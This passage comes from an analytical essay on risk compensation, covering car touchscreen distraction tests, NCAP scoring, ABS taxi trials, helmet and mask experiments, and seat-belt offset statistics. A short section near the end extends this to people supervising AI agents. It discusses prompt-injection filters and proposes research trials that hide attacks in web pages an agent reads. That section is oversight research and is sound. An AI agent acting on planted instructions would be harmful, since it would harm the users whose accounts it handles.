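*Throughput*, in bits per second, is the difficulty divided by the time each tap takes, adjusted for where the finger lands. Drivers managed 2.42 bits per second and people doing the same task without driving managed 5.78, so throughput was 58.1% lower while driving. Each tap took drivers 1.14 seconds instead of 0.56. The people who weren't driving were a separate group of only eight, but the gap is too large for differences between the groups to explain much of it. Low throughput matters only because a slower task divides the driver's attention for longer. Bigger circles didn't help, apparently because the drivers spent their time finding the target rather than hitting it.

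Without the memory task, the drivers looked at the road only 43% of the time. They looked away about 25 times a minute, for an average of 1,207 milliseconds each time. Under the hardest memory task, the average fell to 889 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 17 metres in 1,207 milliseconds and 12 metres in 889. The share of glances longer than two seconds, the limit NHTSA recommends, fell from 16% to 7%.

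With less attention to spare, people took shorter looks, which seems to be the adjustment to added danger that Evans's equation allows for. This didn't make them safer than before, since their lane-keeping was about the same at every level of mental load. The shorter looks may have been needed just to keep it from getting worse. The team had also told everyone to put safe driving first, and people may be less disciplined when driving to work.

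This study compares using a screen with using no controls at all. A driver who is cold will adjust the heating in any car, so the hazard a screen adds is the difference between using the screen and using a knob, which the study didn't test. In *Yes, those big touchscreens in cars are dangerous and buttons are coming*, Haghani (2026) calls a 2020 simulator study by TRL, a transport research company, perhaps the clearest evidence to date. Drivers reacted much more slowly while using a touchscreen, which was as distracting as texting and sometimes more so. But as Haghani describes it, the TRL study has the same problem, because it compared touchscreen use with undistracted driving and voice control rather than with knobs or buttons.

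### On the airfield

The Swedish track test in Vi Bilägare's *Physical buttons outperform touchscreens in new cars, test finds* (2022) did include a car without a touchscreen. The magazine took eleven new cars and a 2005 Volvo V70 to an airfield and had drivers do four tasks at 110 km/h:

- make the cabin two degrees warmer and switch on the defroster and heated seat;
- find a particular radio station, starting with the radio off;
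- reset the trip meter;
- dim the instruments fully and turn off the centre screen.

Vi Bilägare gave the drivers time to learn each car, then timed each task and converted the total into distance travelled. The magazine repeated the test with ten new cars and a 2016 Volvo for *Touchscreens in cars are moving in the wrong direction* (2026).

| Car | Test | Main controls | Distance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
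| Volvo V70 (2005) | 2022 | Large buttons | 306 m | 10.0 s |
| Volvo C40 | 2022 | Touchscreen | 417 m | 13.7 s |
| Volvo XC60 | 2026 | Touchscreen | 485 m | 15.9 s |
| Average | 2022 | Mixed | 756 m | 24.7 s |
| Average | 2026 | Mixed | 813 m | 26.6 s |
| Volvo V60 (2016) | 2026 | Many small buttons | 863 m | 28.2 s |
| MG Marvel R | 2022 | Touchscreen | 1,372 m | 44.9 s |

The rise in the average from 756 to 813 metres, about two seconds of driving, is weak evidence of a trend. The two tests used different cars, and one very slow car, the MG, raised the 2022 average by about 60 metres, more than the whole change between the tests. Some makers improved and others got worse. Tesla's 2026 Model Y needed over 100 metres less than its 2022 Model 3, while the new Mercedes CLA took 35 seconds, 15 more than the GLB took in 2022.

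The clock ran from the moment both hands were on the wheel until the task was complete, and drivers could look up as often as they liked, so they didn't cover these distances without seeing the road. In the 2026 test, the magazine also repeated any run in which the driver left the lane or failed to hold a steady speed. Repeating those runs makes the times comparable, but it discards the runs in which the controls disrupted the driving most.

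### Screens or crowded menus

Times varied far more between cars than between years, and cars with buttons were not consistently faster to use than cars with touchscreens. The 2016 Volvo has buttons but took nearly three times as long as the 2005 Volvo, because its maker had fitted many more functions into smaller controls and menus. The XC60, with nearly everything on its screen, took the least time of the cars tested in 2026. In the 2022 test, BMW's iX had more physical buttons than the Tesla but took seven seconds longer.

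A Swiss test had similar results. The motoring club TCS (2022) used eye tracking to compare three cars with touchscreens and three with screens operated by a rotary controller or touchpad. The touchscreen cars' scores ranged from 34% for a Tesla to 66% for a Volkswagen Golf. A Mazda 3 with a controller got the highest score of the six, 72%, but a Mercedes with a touchpad got only 50%. The test shows that one touchscreen can be much worse than another, but six cars are too few to rank the types of control.

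So crowding seems to cause much of the harm, but screens still contribute because they make crowding cheap. Every extra button costs money to design, build and keep in stock, whereas an extra menu item costs a carmaker very little and can arrive in a software update. The old V70 was quick to operate partly because it had so few functions.

ADAC, a German motoring club, has a longer record. It grades how easy each car it tests is to operate, and a lower grade is better. According to Cape Argus (2026), the average grade worsened from 2.3 in 2019 to 2.7 in 2025, and the worst grade went from 3.2 to 4.0. ADAC blames touchscreens with deeply nested menus, according to the German motoring news service Auto-Medienportal. The grades cover many more cars than the Swedish test, but they are testers' judgments, and the set of models changes over time. ADAC has also decided to mark usability more strictly,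 according to heise online's *Decreasing operating safety*, which will make future grades harder to compare with earlier ones.

ADAC also provides some of the best evidence in favour of touchscreens. For music, navigation and phone calls, its testers found clearly shorter distraction times with a touchscreen than with a rotary controller or touchpad, Auto-Medienportal reports. Drivers can touch an item directly on a touchscreen, whereas with a controller they have to move a highlight to it step by step. This supports replacing a controller with a touchscreen, but not removing the heater knob. The same testers want separate buttons for the wipers, lights, temperature and seat heating. Reversing cameras need a display anyway, so in practice carmakers are choosing which functions to put on it.

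### From seconds to crashes

None of these tests measured crashes. Estimating crashes from the times they measured also requires knowing how often people use the controls and how much riskier driving becomes while they do.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a driver does the four Swedish tasks twice an hour. The 2026 average is 16.6 seconds longer than the old V70's time, so the driver spends an extra 33 seconds an hour on the tasks, or 0.9% of the driving time. If the risk of a crash triples during those seconds, *a* is a little under 0.02. For *a* to reach the 0.15 in the invented example that introduced the formula, the risk during those seconds would have to be 17 times its normal level.

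The estimate could be too low. It treats a second at the screen as no worse than a second at a knob, although a driver can turn a knob while watching the road. It also leaves out all the screen tasks that the old Volvo didn't offer. But the estimate could also be too high, because the testers had to reset the trip meter at 110 km/h, while an ordinary driver can wait for a red light. The driving tests measured little besides how long tasks took, so they can't show whether *a* is closer to 0.02 or 0.15.

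### What the safety ratings reward

Euro NCAP and ANCAP, its counterpart in Australia and New Zealand, began scoring dashboard controls in 2026. Autocar's *New NCAP crash tests target "annoying" ADAS, reward buttons* attributes Euro NCAP's emphasis on buttons to consumer feedback.

Euro NCAP gives 5 points for controls, half for driving functions and half for comfort and entertainment. A car earns the points for a group of functions only if every function in the group passes. The horn, indicators and hazard lights share a group with the gear selector and emergency call button, so a car with its gear selector on the screen gets no points for any of the five. To count as physical, a control must normally move when pressed, and drivers must be able to find it by touch where they expect it.

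Euro NCAP's *General Vehicle Controls Test Procedure* (2025) has the laboratory complete a pass-or-fail checklist, normally with the car stationary. The laboratory doesn't time the tasks or track the driver's eyes, so a car is scored on having a layout that ought to reduce distraction, without any measurement of whether it does.

Some of the rules fit the driving tests poorly. Touch targets must normally be at least 10 millimetres across, yet bigger targets made no difference in the simulator. The rules don't cover the trip meter or instrument lighting, which featured in two of the four Swedish tasks. According to Jervis (2026), in *They’re annoying, but car touchscreen controls won’t be banned*, climate and audio controls may stay on the screen because Euro NCAP doesn't regard them as "time critical". The rules call for a voice command for choosing a radio station. Haghani cites a review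 of 43 studies in which voice control was slightly less distracting than controls that drivers operate by eye and hand, but still more distracting than no task.

Euro NCAP's rules do not require physical controls for its highest rating, although Haghani also writes that both programmes will require them. The Zeekr 7GT, XPENG X9 and AION UT all have five stars, even though each scored only 20% for its driving controls, according to iMagazine's *Fizyczne przyciski wracają do łask. Euro NCAP punktuje obsługę kluczowych funkcji* (2026). A car with that score loses 2 of the 100 points for Safe Driving.

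Points for automatic braking can make up for poor controls, within a limit. Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) sets a minimum score for each stage but allows up to 5 surplus points from one stage to fill a gap in an adjacent one. Automatic braking is scored under Crash Avoidance, which is adjacent to Safe Driving, where controls are scored. Controls are worth 5 points, so a car that scored nothing for them could recover the entire loss through good automatic braking.

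So far, cars have hardly needed that rule, because they can make up the points elsewhere in the Safe Driving stage. Driver monitoring alone is worth 25 points, five times as many as the controls. For full marks, a car must detect when the driver looks away for three or four seconds at a time, or for a total of 10 seconds in 30. It must then give a warning, and its collision warning or automatic braking must act at least 0.2 seconds earlier than it would for an attentive driver. The people in the simulator looked away for about 17 seconds in every 30, so a system like this should have caught them.

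Driver monitoring is a safety feature paired with the screen, and it directly addresses the hazard the screen adds. It also detects drivers who look at their phones or fall asleep, so it could reduce harm that existed before the screen did. This gives Euro NCAP a reasonable basis for giving monitoring more weight than buttons, but the ratio of five to one is a judgement that no one has checked with a driving test.

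ANCAP scores the same four stages out of 100 and requires a minimum score in each for five stars, according to CarExpert's *2026 ANCAP safety protocols are here*. ANCAP also rewards cars that adapt their safety systems to the driver's alertness.

The first two cars that Euro NCAP rated under its new rules show how little a car's controls count towards its score. BMW's iX3 got full marks for its driving controls and 73% for Safe Driving. The Zeekr got 79% despite what Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026) calls "a poor score for general vehicle controls", helped by maximum marks for detecting acute distraction and drowsiness. A car needs only 60% for Safe Driving to get five stars this year, but the threshold rises to 70% in 2027 and 80% after that. With the same scores in 2028, the Zeekr would be one point short and could borrow that point from Crash Avoidance, where it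 got 89%. The BMW would be seven points short, could borrow only three, and would drop to four stars.

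## Experiments on whether protection makes people less careful

Euro NCAP awards points for automatic braking based on how well it performs, and does not account for whether drivers become less careful once they have it. The offset fraction *b* measures that response. The most direct way to estimate *b* is to give some people a protection, withhold it from others and compare how the two groups behave.

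### The Munich taxis

The Munich taxi trial was designed to test risk homeostasis, a theory which implies that better brakes shouldn't reduce crashes in the long run. In the trial, antilock brakes left the number of crashes unchanged. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (*Improved safety through improved technical measures*) chose antilock brakes because this technology had done well in tests but few cars had it yet. They assigned drivers to taxis at random, so the drivers with and without antilock brakes should have been equally careful at the start. They collected crash data from 1981 to 1983, then measured acceleration, driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

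*Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) describes a comparison of taxis that were identical except that some had antilock brakes. The taxis with antilock brakes crashed slightly more often, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, turned more sharply in curves, kept to their lanes less accurately and got into more "traffic conflicts", in which someone has to act quickly to avoid a collision. They also braked very hard more often, but this is ambiguous, because a car with better brakes can slow down more sharply even if its driver is no less careful. Better brakes would not explain the less accurate lane-keeping.

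Aschenbrenner and Biehl also analysed a year of crashes at the same taxi company. Neither the number of crashes nor their severity differed between taxis with and without antilock brakes, and the taxis with the brakes had more crashes on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most. Evans judged the offset to be only partial because the brakes seemed to prevent worse crashes than they induced, but that argument fails if severity was really the same for both groups.

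Some of the riskier driving probably came from a misunderstanding. Färber, Färber and Popp report in *Evaluation of In-vehicle safety devices* (1998) that drivers in the study expected too much of the brakes. Many believed the brakes shortened braking distances on any surface, and some thought they improved control even when the driver wasn't braking. A driver who overestimates a safeguard can unintentionally add more risk than it removes.

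The crash totals are weaker evidence for risk homeostasis than they look, partly because the engineering effect may have been small. Färber and colleagues describe an experiment in which 77 drivers with no experience of antilock brakes tried five manoeuvres with and without them. With the brakes, drivers coped about six times as often when one side of the car had less grip than the other. In a curve, the car without them left the road about 2.7 times as often. But the brakes did not significantly improve straight-line braking or swerving around an obstacle. When an obstacle appeared suddenly, most drivers only braked, even when they knew they had to brake and steer together to avoid it. A protection that drivers don't know how to use will have little effect on crashes, however carefully they drive.

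The other reason is chance. If antilock brakes cut crashes by 15%, a trial with two equal groups would need about 1,200 crashes in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To detect a 10% cut, it would need more than twice as many. The Munich trial is good evidence that *b* was above zero, because the drivers' behaviour changed in several ways, but much weaker evidence that *b* was exactly 1.

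### A helmet that offered no protection

The taxi drivers were taking risks that their brakes could plausibly reduce. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, tested whether protection encourages risks unrelated to it. They told 80 people that their eye movements were being tracked, then randomly gave each person an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. The tracker didn't work, and nobody described the helmet as safety equipment.

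The participants played a computer game in which each press of a button inflated a balloon and earned pretend money. They could bank the money at any time, but lost it if the balloon burst, which happened at a random point between 1 and 128 presses. On balloons that didn't burst, people in helmets averaged 40.4 presses per balloon and people in caps averaged 31.1, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations. The helmet group also scored 0.73 standard deviations higher on a questionnaire measuring desire for thrills and new experiences. Anxiety did not differ between the groups, so the helmet didn't seem to increase risk-taking by calming people.

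The helmet group took more risk in this game and played better as a result. If the balloon is equally likely to burst at any point, the best strategy is to stop at 64 presses, and stopping at 40 earns about 17% more on average than stopping at 31. The experiment measured boldness, which here meant being less overcautious but in a car might mean speeding.

Radun and Lajunen's more basic objection, in *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect*, is that the experimenters may have unintentionally conveyed their expectations to participants. They knew which result they hoped for and spent time fitting the equipment to each person's head. Gamble and Walker also didn't report where they found their participants. If these were students at the same university, some may have known about the laboratory's well-publicised helmet research. Radun and Lajunen note that experimenters' expectations have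 produced effects as large as one standard deviation in other kinds of study, but they know of no comparable experiment that would show how large the effect was here.

An attempted replication did not find the increase in risk-taking. In *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control* (2019), Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues kept the false eye tracker but used a different game, with real money and 40 participants. In each round, people chose between an even chance of 11 cents or nothing and a safer gamble with the same average payout, such as an even chance of 5 or 6 cents. The helmet group wasn't generally more inclined to take the riskier gamble. It averaged 22.5 on the thrill-seeking questionnaire, against 22.1 for the control group, so the earlier difference on that questionnaire did not replicate either.

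Schmidt and colleagues did find that a brain signal they associate with impulse control was weaker in people wearing helmets. These people chose the riskier gamble about half the time, no matter how safe the alternative was. The researchers interpret this as indifference to risk, which is possible but is a different effect from the one they set out to replicate. With only 20 people in each group, the replication had slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting a difference in risk-taking as large as the one in the original experiment, so it doesn't rule one out. Together, the two experiments give little reason to think that protection makes people bolder about unrelated risks.

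Experiments on actual cycling have had mixed results. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites one study in which helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed and another in which men, but not women, rode faster with a helmet. Gamble and Walker discuss a downhill test by Fyhri and Phillips in which people who normally wore helmets rode more cautiously without one, while people who didn't normally wear them did not speed up when given one. Taking away a familiar protection may therefore change behaviour more than adding a new one, so an experiment that only removes a safeguard could give a misleading value for *b*.

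### Standing closer to a mask

One of the two experiments in *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* was much larger than the helmet studies. In the summer of 2021, researchers, sometimes wearing a surgical mask, stopped pedestrians in Paris to ask for directions. The researcher started one metre away and then stood still, so only the pedestrian could change the distance. Across more than 4,500 encounters, pedestrians came between 1 and 4 centimetres closer when the researcher wore a mask.

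A separate experiment in virtual reality found a larger response. Its 64 participants were told that the characters they approached might carry an airborne disease, and they stopped 12 to 18% closer to characters wearing masks. People came closer the more they thought the mask lowered their chance of infection, and those who thought it made no difference showed no clear change in distance.

To test whether standing closer could cancel the mask's protection, the researchers used a formula for how infection risk falls with distance. They chose unfavourable values, assuming that the mask only halved the risk and that people stood 15 centimetres closer because of it. Standing that much closer would have to double the infection risk to cancel the protection completely. It didn't for any of the age and gender groups, even for people who already stood unusually close. So *b* was below 1 if the formula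 is roughly right, but the researchers assumed its shape, and neither experiment measured infections.

The researchers count the link between perceived risk and distance as support for risk homeostasis. But under Wilde's thermostat model, people should choose distances that bring perceived risk back to about the same level with or without the mask. Instead, participants in virtual reality rated the chance of infection at their chosen distances 36 to 51% lower when the character wore a mask. They gave up only part of the protection they believed they had, as people would if they were simply weighing safety against the awkwardness of standing too far away.

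Other studies of masks have had mixed results on whether people compensate. Most of those published since the start of the pandemic found that people stood closer, but at least one found no such effect and another found that people kept a greater distance, which may be because a mask reminds some people that there is a disease to avoid.

### Hedlund's four conditions

Hedlund, whose lecture supplied the image of people "using up" safety, also proposed conditions for predicting when they will do it. As Vrolix summarises them, people are unlikely to compensate for a safety measure unless:

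- they notice it;
- it affects them, for example by making a task easier or making them feel safer;
- they have a motive to change what they do;
- they are free to change it.

The first condition fits an experiment with antilock brakes in Canada. Researchers showed some of the 81 participants how much control the brakes gave them, and those people then drove faster in curves, accelerated harder and pressed the brake pedal harder than the rest. The helmet experiment, in which people took more risks without thinking of the helmet as protection, is at most a weak counterexample because its result failed to replicate. The mask experiment supports the second condition, since people who didn't feel safer didn't come closer.

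The third condition could explain why the taxi drivers responded so much more than the pedestrians. A taxi driver who arrives sooner can pick up another fare, while someone giving directions gains almost nothing by standing closer. But one can find a suitable motive after seeing almost any result. A proper test would vary the reward for taking a risk while keeping the protection the same, which neither trial did. Both trials also left people free to adapt, so they don't test the fourth condition.

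Hedlund's conditions may explain why drivers seem to respond more to brakes than to airbags. Better brakes change how the car feels every day, whereas an airbag does nothing until a crash. Vrolix describes a study of taxis driving between Oslo and its airport. Taxis with antilock brakes followed the vehicle ahead at an average gap of 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without. The researchers concluded that drivers compensate more for antilock brakes than for airbags. But they hadn't assigned the taxis at random, so drivers who tailgate may have been more likely to have antilock brakes.

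Seat belts fit this pattern less well. They make a crash less harmful without making it less likely, yet people in a go-kart experiment drove faster when they put on a belt after first driving without one. They may have sped up because they had just felt the difference, a comparison drivers don't get with an airbag.

### Supervising a system that is usually right

None of these experiments involved AI, so using their values of *b* for AI users would be a guess. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance behind slower traffic, is a closer comparison because drivers using it, like people supervising an AI agent, have to watch a system that usually works and take over when it doesn't.

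Three experiments that Vrolix describes suggest that drivers watch less carefully when the system is on:

- On a closed track, 18 drivers had to brake when they saw the brake lights of the car ahead. With adaptive cruise control, they did so within a safe time about a third less often.
- In a simulator, drivers came up behind a line of stationary cars, which the system could not detect. Those using it reacted too late and crashed more often than unassisted drivers, even though they had been told about its limits.
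- In another study, 4 of 12 drivers hit the car in front when the system failed. Their speed and following distance had been the same with the system as without it.

The last result shows why experiments should measure attention as well as speed and following distance. A researcher who recorded only those two would have concluded that the drivers hadn't changed their behaviour, when they had stopped paying enough attention to take over. The simulator result also suggests that telling people about a system's limits may not be enough to keep them alert.

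By Hedlund's conditions, a prompt injection filter that users don't see should have little effect on their behavior, but assuring them that the agent is protected could make them check its work less. They have a strong motive to check less because checking takes time, and they are usually free to skip it. Source citations could lead users to check more, because they make an answer easier to check, or less, because they make it look as though someone has already checked it.

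A good trial would randomly give users the safeguard or withhold it, then count separately how often they accept correct and incorrect answers, because relying more on an assistant is a mistake only when the assistant is wrong. Such a trial need not endanger anyone. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) had people lay shingles on a real sloping roof while virtual reality made them feel 20 feet off the ground, and varied the level of protection. In a trial with an AI agent, researchers could set up an imitation bank account and hide attacks in the web pages the agent reads.

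Labels on false or AI-generated content could also make people too trusting of content without labels. Some extra trust is justified. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 articles are false and a label correctly marks half of the false ones. Then 10 of the 90 unlabelled articles are false, so the chance that an unlabelled article is false falls from 20% to 11%. If the label catches only a tenth of the false articles, the chance falls only to 18%. An experiment in which people believe unlabelled articles more therefore shows harm only if their trust rises by more than the label's accuracy justifies. A label that only identifies AI-generated content justifies extra trust in the rest only if AI-generated articles are more likely to be false.

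### What happens after the experiment

The encounters in Paris lasted only as long as it takes to ask for directions, and the second helmet experiment lasted about 90 minutes. People may need much longer to learn how much extra risk they can take with a safeguard. In a Dutch experiment on a 105-kilometre motorway route, drivers who didn't normally wear seat belts drove faster when they had to wear one. At a follow-up, new belt wearers were still adapting, driving faster and following other cars more closely.

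Extra caution can also wear off. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, road deaths and injuries fell sharply, apparently because drivers found the change alarming. Vrolix reports that accident rates returned to their previous levels within a year. A month-long experiment would have recorded the large improvement but not the return to earlier rates. Färber and colleagues surveyed in-car safety systems in 1998 and, for most of them, found no long-term studies of how drivers' attitudes to risk changed.

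Short experiments with AI agents have another problem, because researchers have to plant enough errors to measure whether people catch them. If one task in five contains an attack, participants soon learn that checking is worthwhile. Someone whose agent has handled a thousand tasks without an attack may have stopped checking by the time the first attack arrives.

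## Road death statistics after seat belts, airbags and antilock brakes

Most experiments end before drivers have fully adapted to a new protection. Road records avoid that problem because they run for decades, but they can't show how many people would have died without the protection. Economists have to estimate that number to calculate the offset fraction *b*, and their values for *b* differ largely because they estimate it in different ways.

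### Peltzman's prediction

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required several new safety features in cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Peltzman estimated how many lives these rules had saved by comparing the actual road death rate with the rate he predicted for the same period without the rules. He based the prediction on earlier trends in road deaths and on economic and other conditions.

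His most confident finding, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". If the rules should have saved lives but saved none, *b* is 1.

Accounts differ on who was harmed. In the usual version, fewer car occupants died but more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists did, so drivers kept some of the protection while the danger to others rose. In his interview with Strong, however, Peltzman recalls that the rules caused more crashes but made each one less harmful, and that the number of drivers killed stayed the same. Drivers would then have kept none of the protection, and any extra deaths outside the car would push *b* above 1. Peltzman was more cautious in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), a short book on the same research, where he called the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver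 risk-taking".

The result depends heavily on the prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers expect the rules to cut deaths by 15% and that 100 people die. If the equation predicts 100 deaths without the rules, *b* is 1. If it should have predicted 110, the rules cut deaths by 9% and *b* is 0.4. Joksch (1976), in *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, reconstructed the equations and found them too unstable to be useful for prediction. Peltzman had also made comparisons that didn't rely on trends over time, but these disagreed with the trend equations about important factors.

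Leon Robertson objected to both the data and the theory in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977). For example, Peltzman grouped motorcyclists with other people killed outside cars, so a rise in motorcycling would increase those deaths even if car drivers behaved as before. Robertson adjusted the model for motorcycles and removed some of Peltzman's indirect measures, which he thought distorted the results. The adjusted model showed that regulation had reduced deaths.

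Other economists also estimated smaller offsets from national figures. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but the engineering effects of the safety devices seemed to "swamp" it, which puts *b* above 0 but well below 1. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset.

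Within ten years, similar methods had produced values of *b* from about 0 to about 1. More such national data would probably not show which value is right. The data cover only one country, the United States, and its roads, drinking habits and average driver age were changing while its cars were becoming safer. A few decades of annual totals can't separate the effects of all these changes.

Peltzman no longer defends his estimate. He told Strong that the work was "primitive" and that he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He says that his critics accept the basic theory of an offsetting response and that the continuing debate is about its size in specific cases. This slightly overstates the agreement, since Robertson argued that the evidence didn't support the theory at all. But size is the right question, because a *b* of 0.1 and a *b* of 0.9 would both mean that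 drivers compensate.

### Comparing states

A belt protects only people who wear it, and the rules of the 1960s required carmakers to fit belts without requiring anyone to use them. New York became the first state to require belt use in December 1984. Cohen and Einav reported in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003) that average use in states without such a law was about 30%. If a belt cuts the wearer's risk of death by 45%, 30% use cuts deaths by only about 13.5%. A researcher who expected the full 45% might conclude that *b* was 0.7, even though nobody had changed how they drove.

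Cohen and Einav therefore collected figures on seat belt use as well as deaths for every state from 1983 to 1997. States passed seat belt laws in different years, so they could compare states that had just acquired a law with states that hadn't, while allowing for nationwide changes. They looked separately at deaths of people outside cars, such as pedestrians, because seat belts could affect those deaths only by changing how people drive.

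Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time, counting only the changes in belt use that the laws explained. They found that belts clearly saved occupants' lives, while the effect on people outside cars was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In their simplest comparison, states with higher belt use had more deaths per mile, both inside and outside cars, but this could be because people buckle up more where driving is dangerous. Cohen and Einav think this is why some previous studies, including Garbacz's later ones, found evidence of compensation.

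A law that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt raised belt use by about 22 percentage points. If use rose from 30% to 52%, Cohen and Einav's estimate would be compatible with anything from 14% fewer deaths outside cars to 11% more. To cancel the whole benefit of the extra belt use, drivers would have to crash about 13% more often. If deaths outside cars rise in step with crashes, that increase is above the estimate's range, so a complete offset is unlikely, but a large partial one is still possible.

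Cohen and Einav also estimated that raising national belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, far fewer than the government's estimate of 5,536. If riskier driving accounted for the whole gap, *b* would be between about 0.5 and 0.7. But a belt law could also save fewer lives than expected without making anyone drive worse, if the people who start wearing a belt because of it are fairly cautious drivers who rarely crash, while the most dangerous drivers ignore it.

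*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended the data to 2019, by which time 21 more states had let police stop drivers for not wearing a belt. These laws were associated with 5 to 9% fewer occupant deaths. Most versions of the analysis showed no rise in deaths among people outside cars. But when the economists gave more weight to states with more people, three of four versions showed a significant rise in these deaths after states tightened an existing law.

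Their results also show no sign that drivers compensate more as they get used to a protection. Occupant deaths fell by about 5% in the year a law took effect, and after four or more years they were about 9% lower. If drivers had gradually responded to the protection by driving faster, the safety benefit should have faded, as it did after Sweden switched to driving on the right. A continuing rise in belt use could have hidden some fading.

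### Who chooses the safer car

A belt law applies to everyone in a state, but drivers in the early 1990s could choose whether to buy a car with airbags or antilock brakes. That choice creates a problem called *selection*. Even if no driver changes behaviour, cars with airbags may crash less because cautious people buy them, or more because careless people buy them for the extra protection.

A dispute about airbags shows how easily riskier driving can be confused with a difference in who is driving. Peterson, Hoffer and Millner found in 1995 that injury claims rose on car models after the makers added airbags, as would happen if drivers responded to the added protection by taking more risks. Harless and Hoffer later asked whether the result came from including rental cars, whose drivers may differ from people driving their own cars.

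Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed individual drivers by surveying 1,307 people in Washington State about their cars and matching the answers to official accident records for 1992 to 1996. During those years, 271 of the drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes.

Their model jointly estimates who buys each device and who crashes. To separate the two, the economists needed factors that affect the purchase but not the driving, so they used insurance discounts and whether the driver had owned another car with the same device. The second choice is doubtful because people who repeatedly buy cars with airbags may also drive more carefully.

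People who bought cars with airbags or antilock brakes seemed to be more safety-conscious than other drivers, which national or state totals could not have shown. A simple comparison of cars with and without the devices would have overstated their benefits. After allowing for this, Winston and colleagues found that neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. They concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for quicker trips.

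The original sample is too small to support that conclusion, with only 16 accidents involving an evident injury or worse. The best estimate was that airbags cut the probability of such an accident by 20%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly range from a 69% cut to a 29% rise. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the reduction in injuries that engineers had expected. The main text gives 20%, which would make *b* zero, while a footnote gives up to 40%, which would make it 0.5. Even with the 40% figure, the plausible range for *b* runs from about −0.7 to 1.7.

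Winston and colleagues had no data on how fast or how carefully people drove, so they inferred the change in behaviour from the missing safety benefit, much as Peltzman had. They fairly point out that an offset isn't necessarily a waste, because drivers who use a safer car to get somewhere faster have gained something they value.

### The same person in a different car

Hoy, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *New Safety Technologies and Vehicle Safety*, explain why selection can work in either direction. Some drivers buy better protection because they are especially afraid of crashing, and they already drive carefully. Others find careful driving tiresome and buy protection as a substitute for it. Both groups buy the same car, but their accident rates differed beforehand and may change differently afterwards.

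The economists used about 2.4 million Taiwanese insurance records from 2011 and 2012, which cover claims for injuries to people other than the insured driver. These records suit a study of airbags because an airbag can't prevent a crash or protect a pedestrian. If the same person injures more or fewer people after getting different airbags, the airbags can have contributed only by changing how that person drives.

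In the full data, cars with airbags in both front and back had fewer claims. Cautious buyers choosing these cars would explain the difference, and any tendency to drive less carefully because of the airbags was too weak to reverse it. Hoy and colleagues then looked at the 17,002 people who changed cars between the two years, comparing each person's claims in one year with their claims in the other. This removes the effect of cautious people choosing these cars, as long as each person's attitude to risk stayed the same.

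People who moved to a car with worse airbags were less likely to see their claims rise, as if they had become more careful, which is what risk compensation predicts. It also predicts more claims among people who moved to better airbags, but the study found no significant effect there. People who moved to better brakes were more likely to see their claims fall, so any offset for brakes was probably incomplete.

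The finding about worse airbags rests on very few accidents. Only 5.5% of those who changed cars, or about 935 people, got worse airbags. About 1% of drivers in the full data made a claim each year, so this group would have made only about nine claims a year. People also change cars when their lives change. Someone who has just had a child might buy a different car and drive more carefully for reasons unrelated to its airbags. Hoy and colleagues acknowledge that safety features come bundled with a car's other features, which may be why people buy it. They don't estimate *b*, since that would require knowing how much each device should have reduced harm.

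### Racing drivers

Stock-car racing avoids several of these problems. NASCAR, which runs the main American series, decides what safety equipment everyone must have, so drivers can't choose safer cars. They also race repeatedly on the same tracks, mostly in dry weather, and wear their harnesses. In *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, Sobel and Nesbit (2007) tested how NASCAR drivers responded as their cars became safer, and found strong evidence that they compensated by driving more recklessly.

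The evidence that NASCAR drivers offset safety improvements is strong, but the offset itself is small. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) reports an estimate, from races between 1972 and 1993, that a 10% improvement in safety led to about 2% more reckless driving. If that means 2% more crashes, each 10% less likely to injure the driver, then injuries fall by 8.2% and *b* is about 0.2. Sobel and Nesbit themselves say that the extra recklessness wasn't enough to raise the number of injuries. Insurance Journal's headline *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) is therefore misleading, unless one counts wrecked cars rather than injured people.

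Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, compared races before and after NASCAR made head-and-neck restraints compulsory. They found more crashes after the rule, and more risk to spectators and pit crews, whom the restraints did not protect. However, anything else that changed in the sport at about the same time could also have affected the number of crashes.

Formula One has the largest offset in racing. Potter (2011), in *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior*, estimated that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, which makes *b* about 1. The response was larger when the analysis considered only changes in how likely a crash was to kill the driver. It would be unwise to apply the result to ordinary driving, because it comes from a small group of exceptional drivers in a decade when the cars were changing quickly.

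### Speeding tickets

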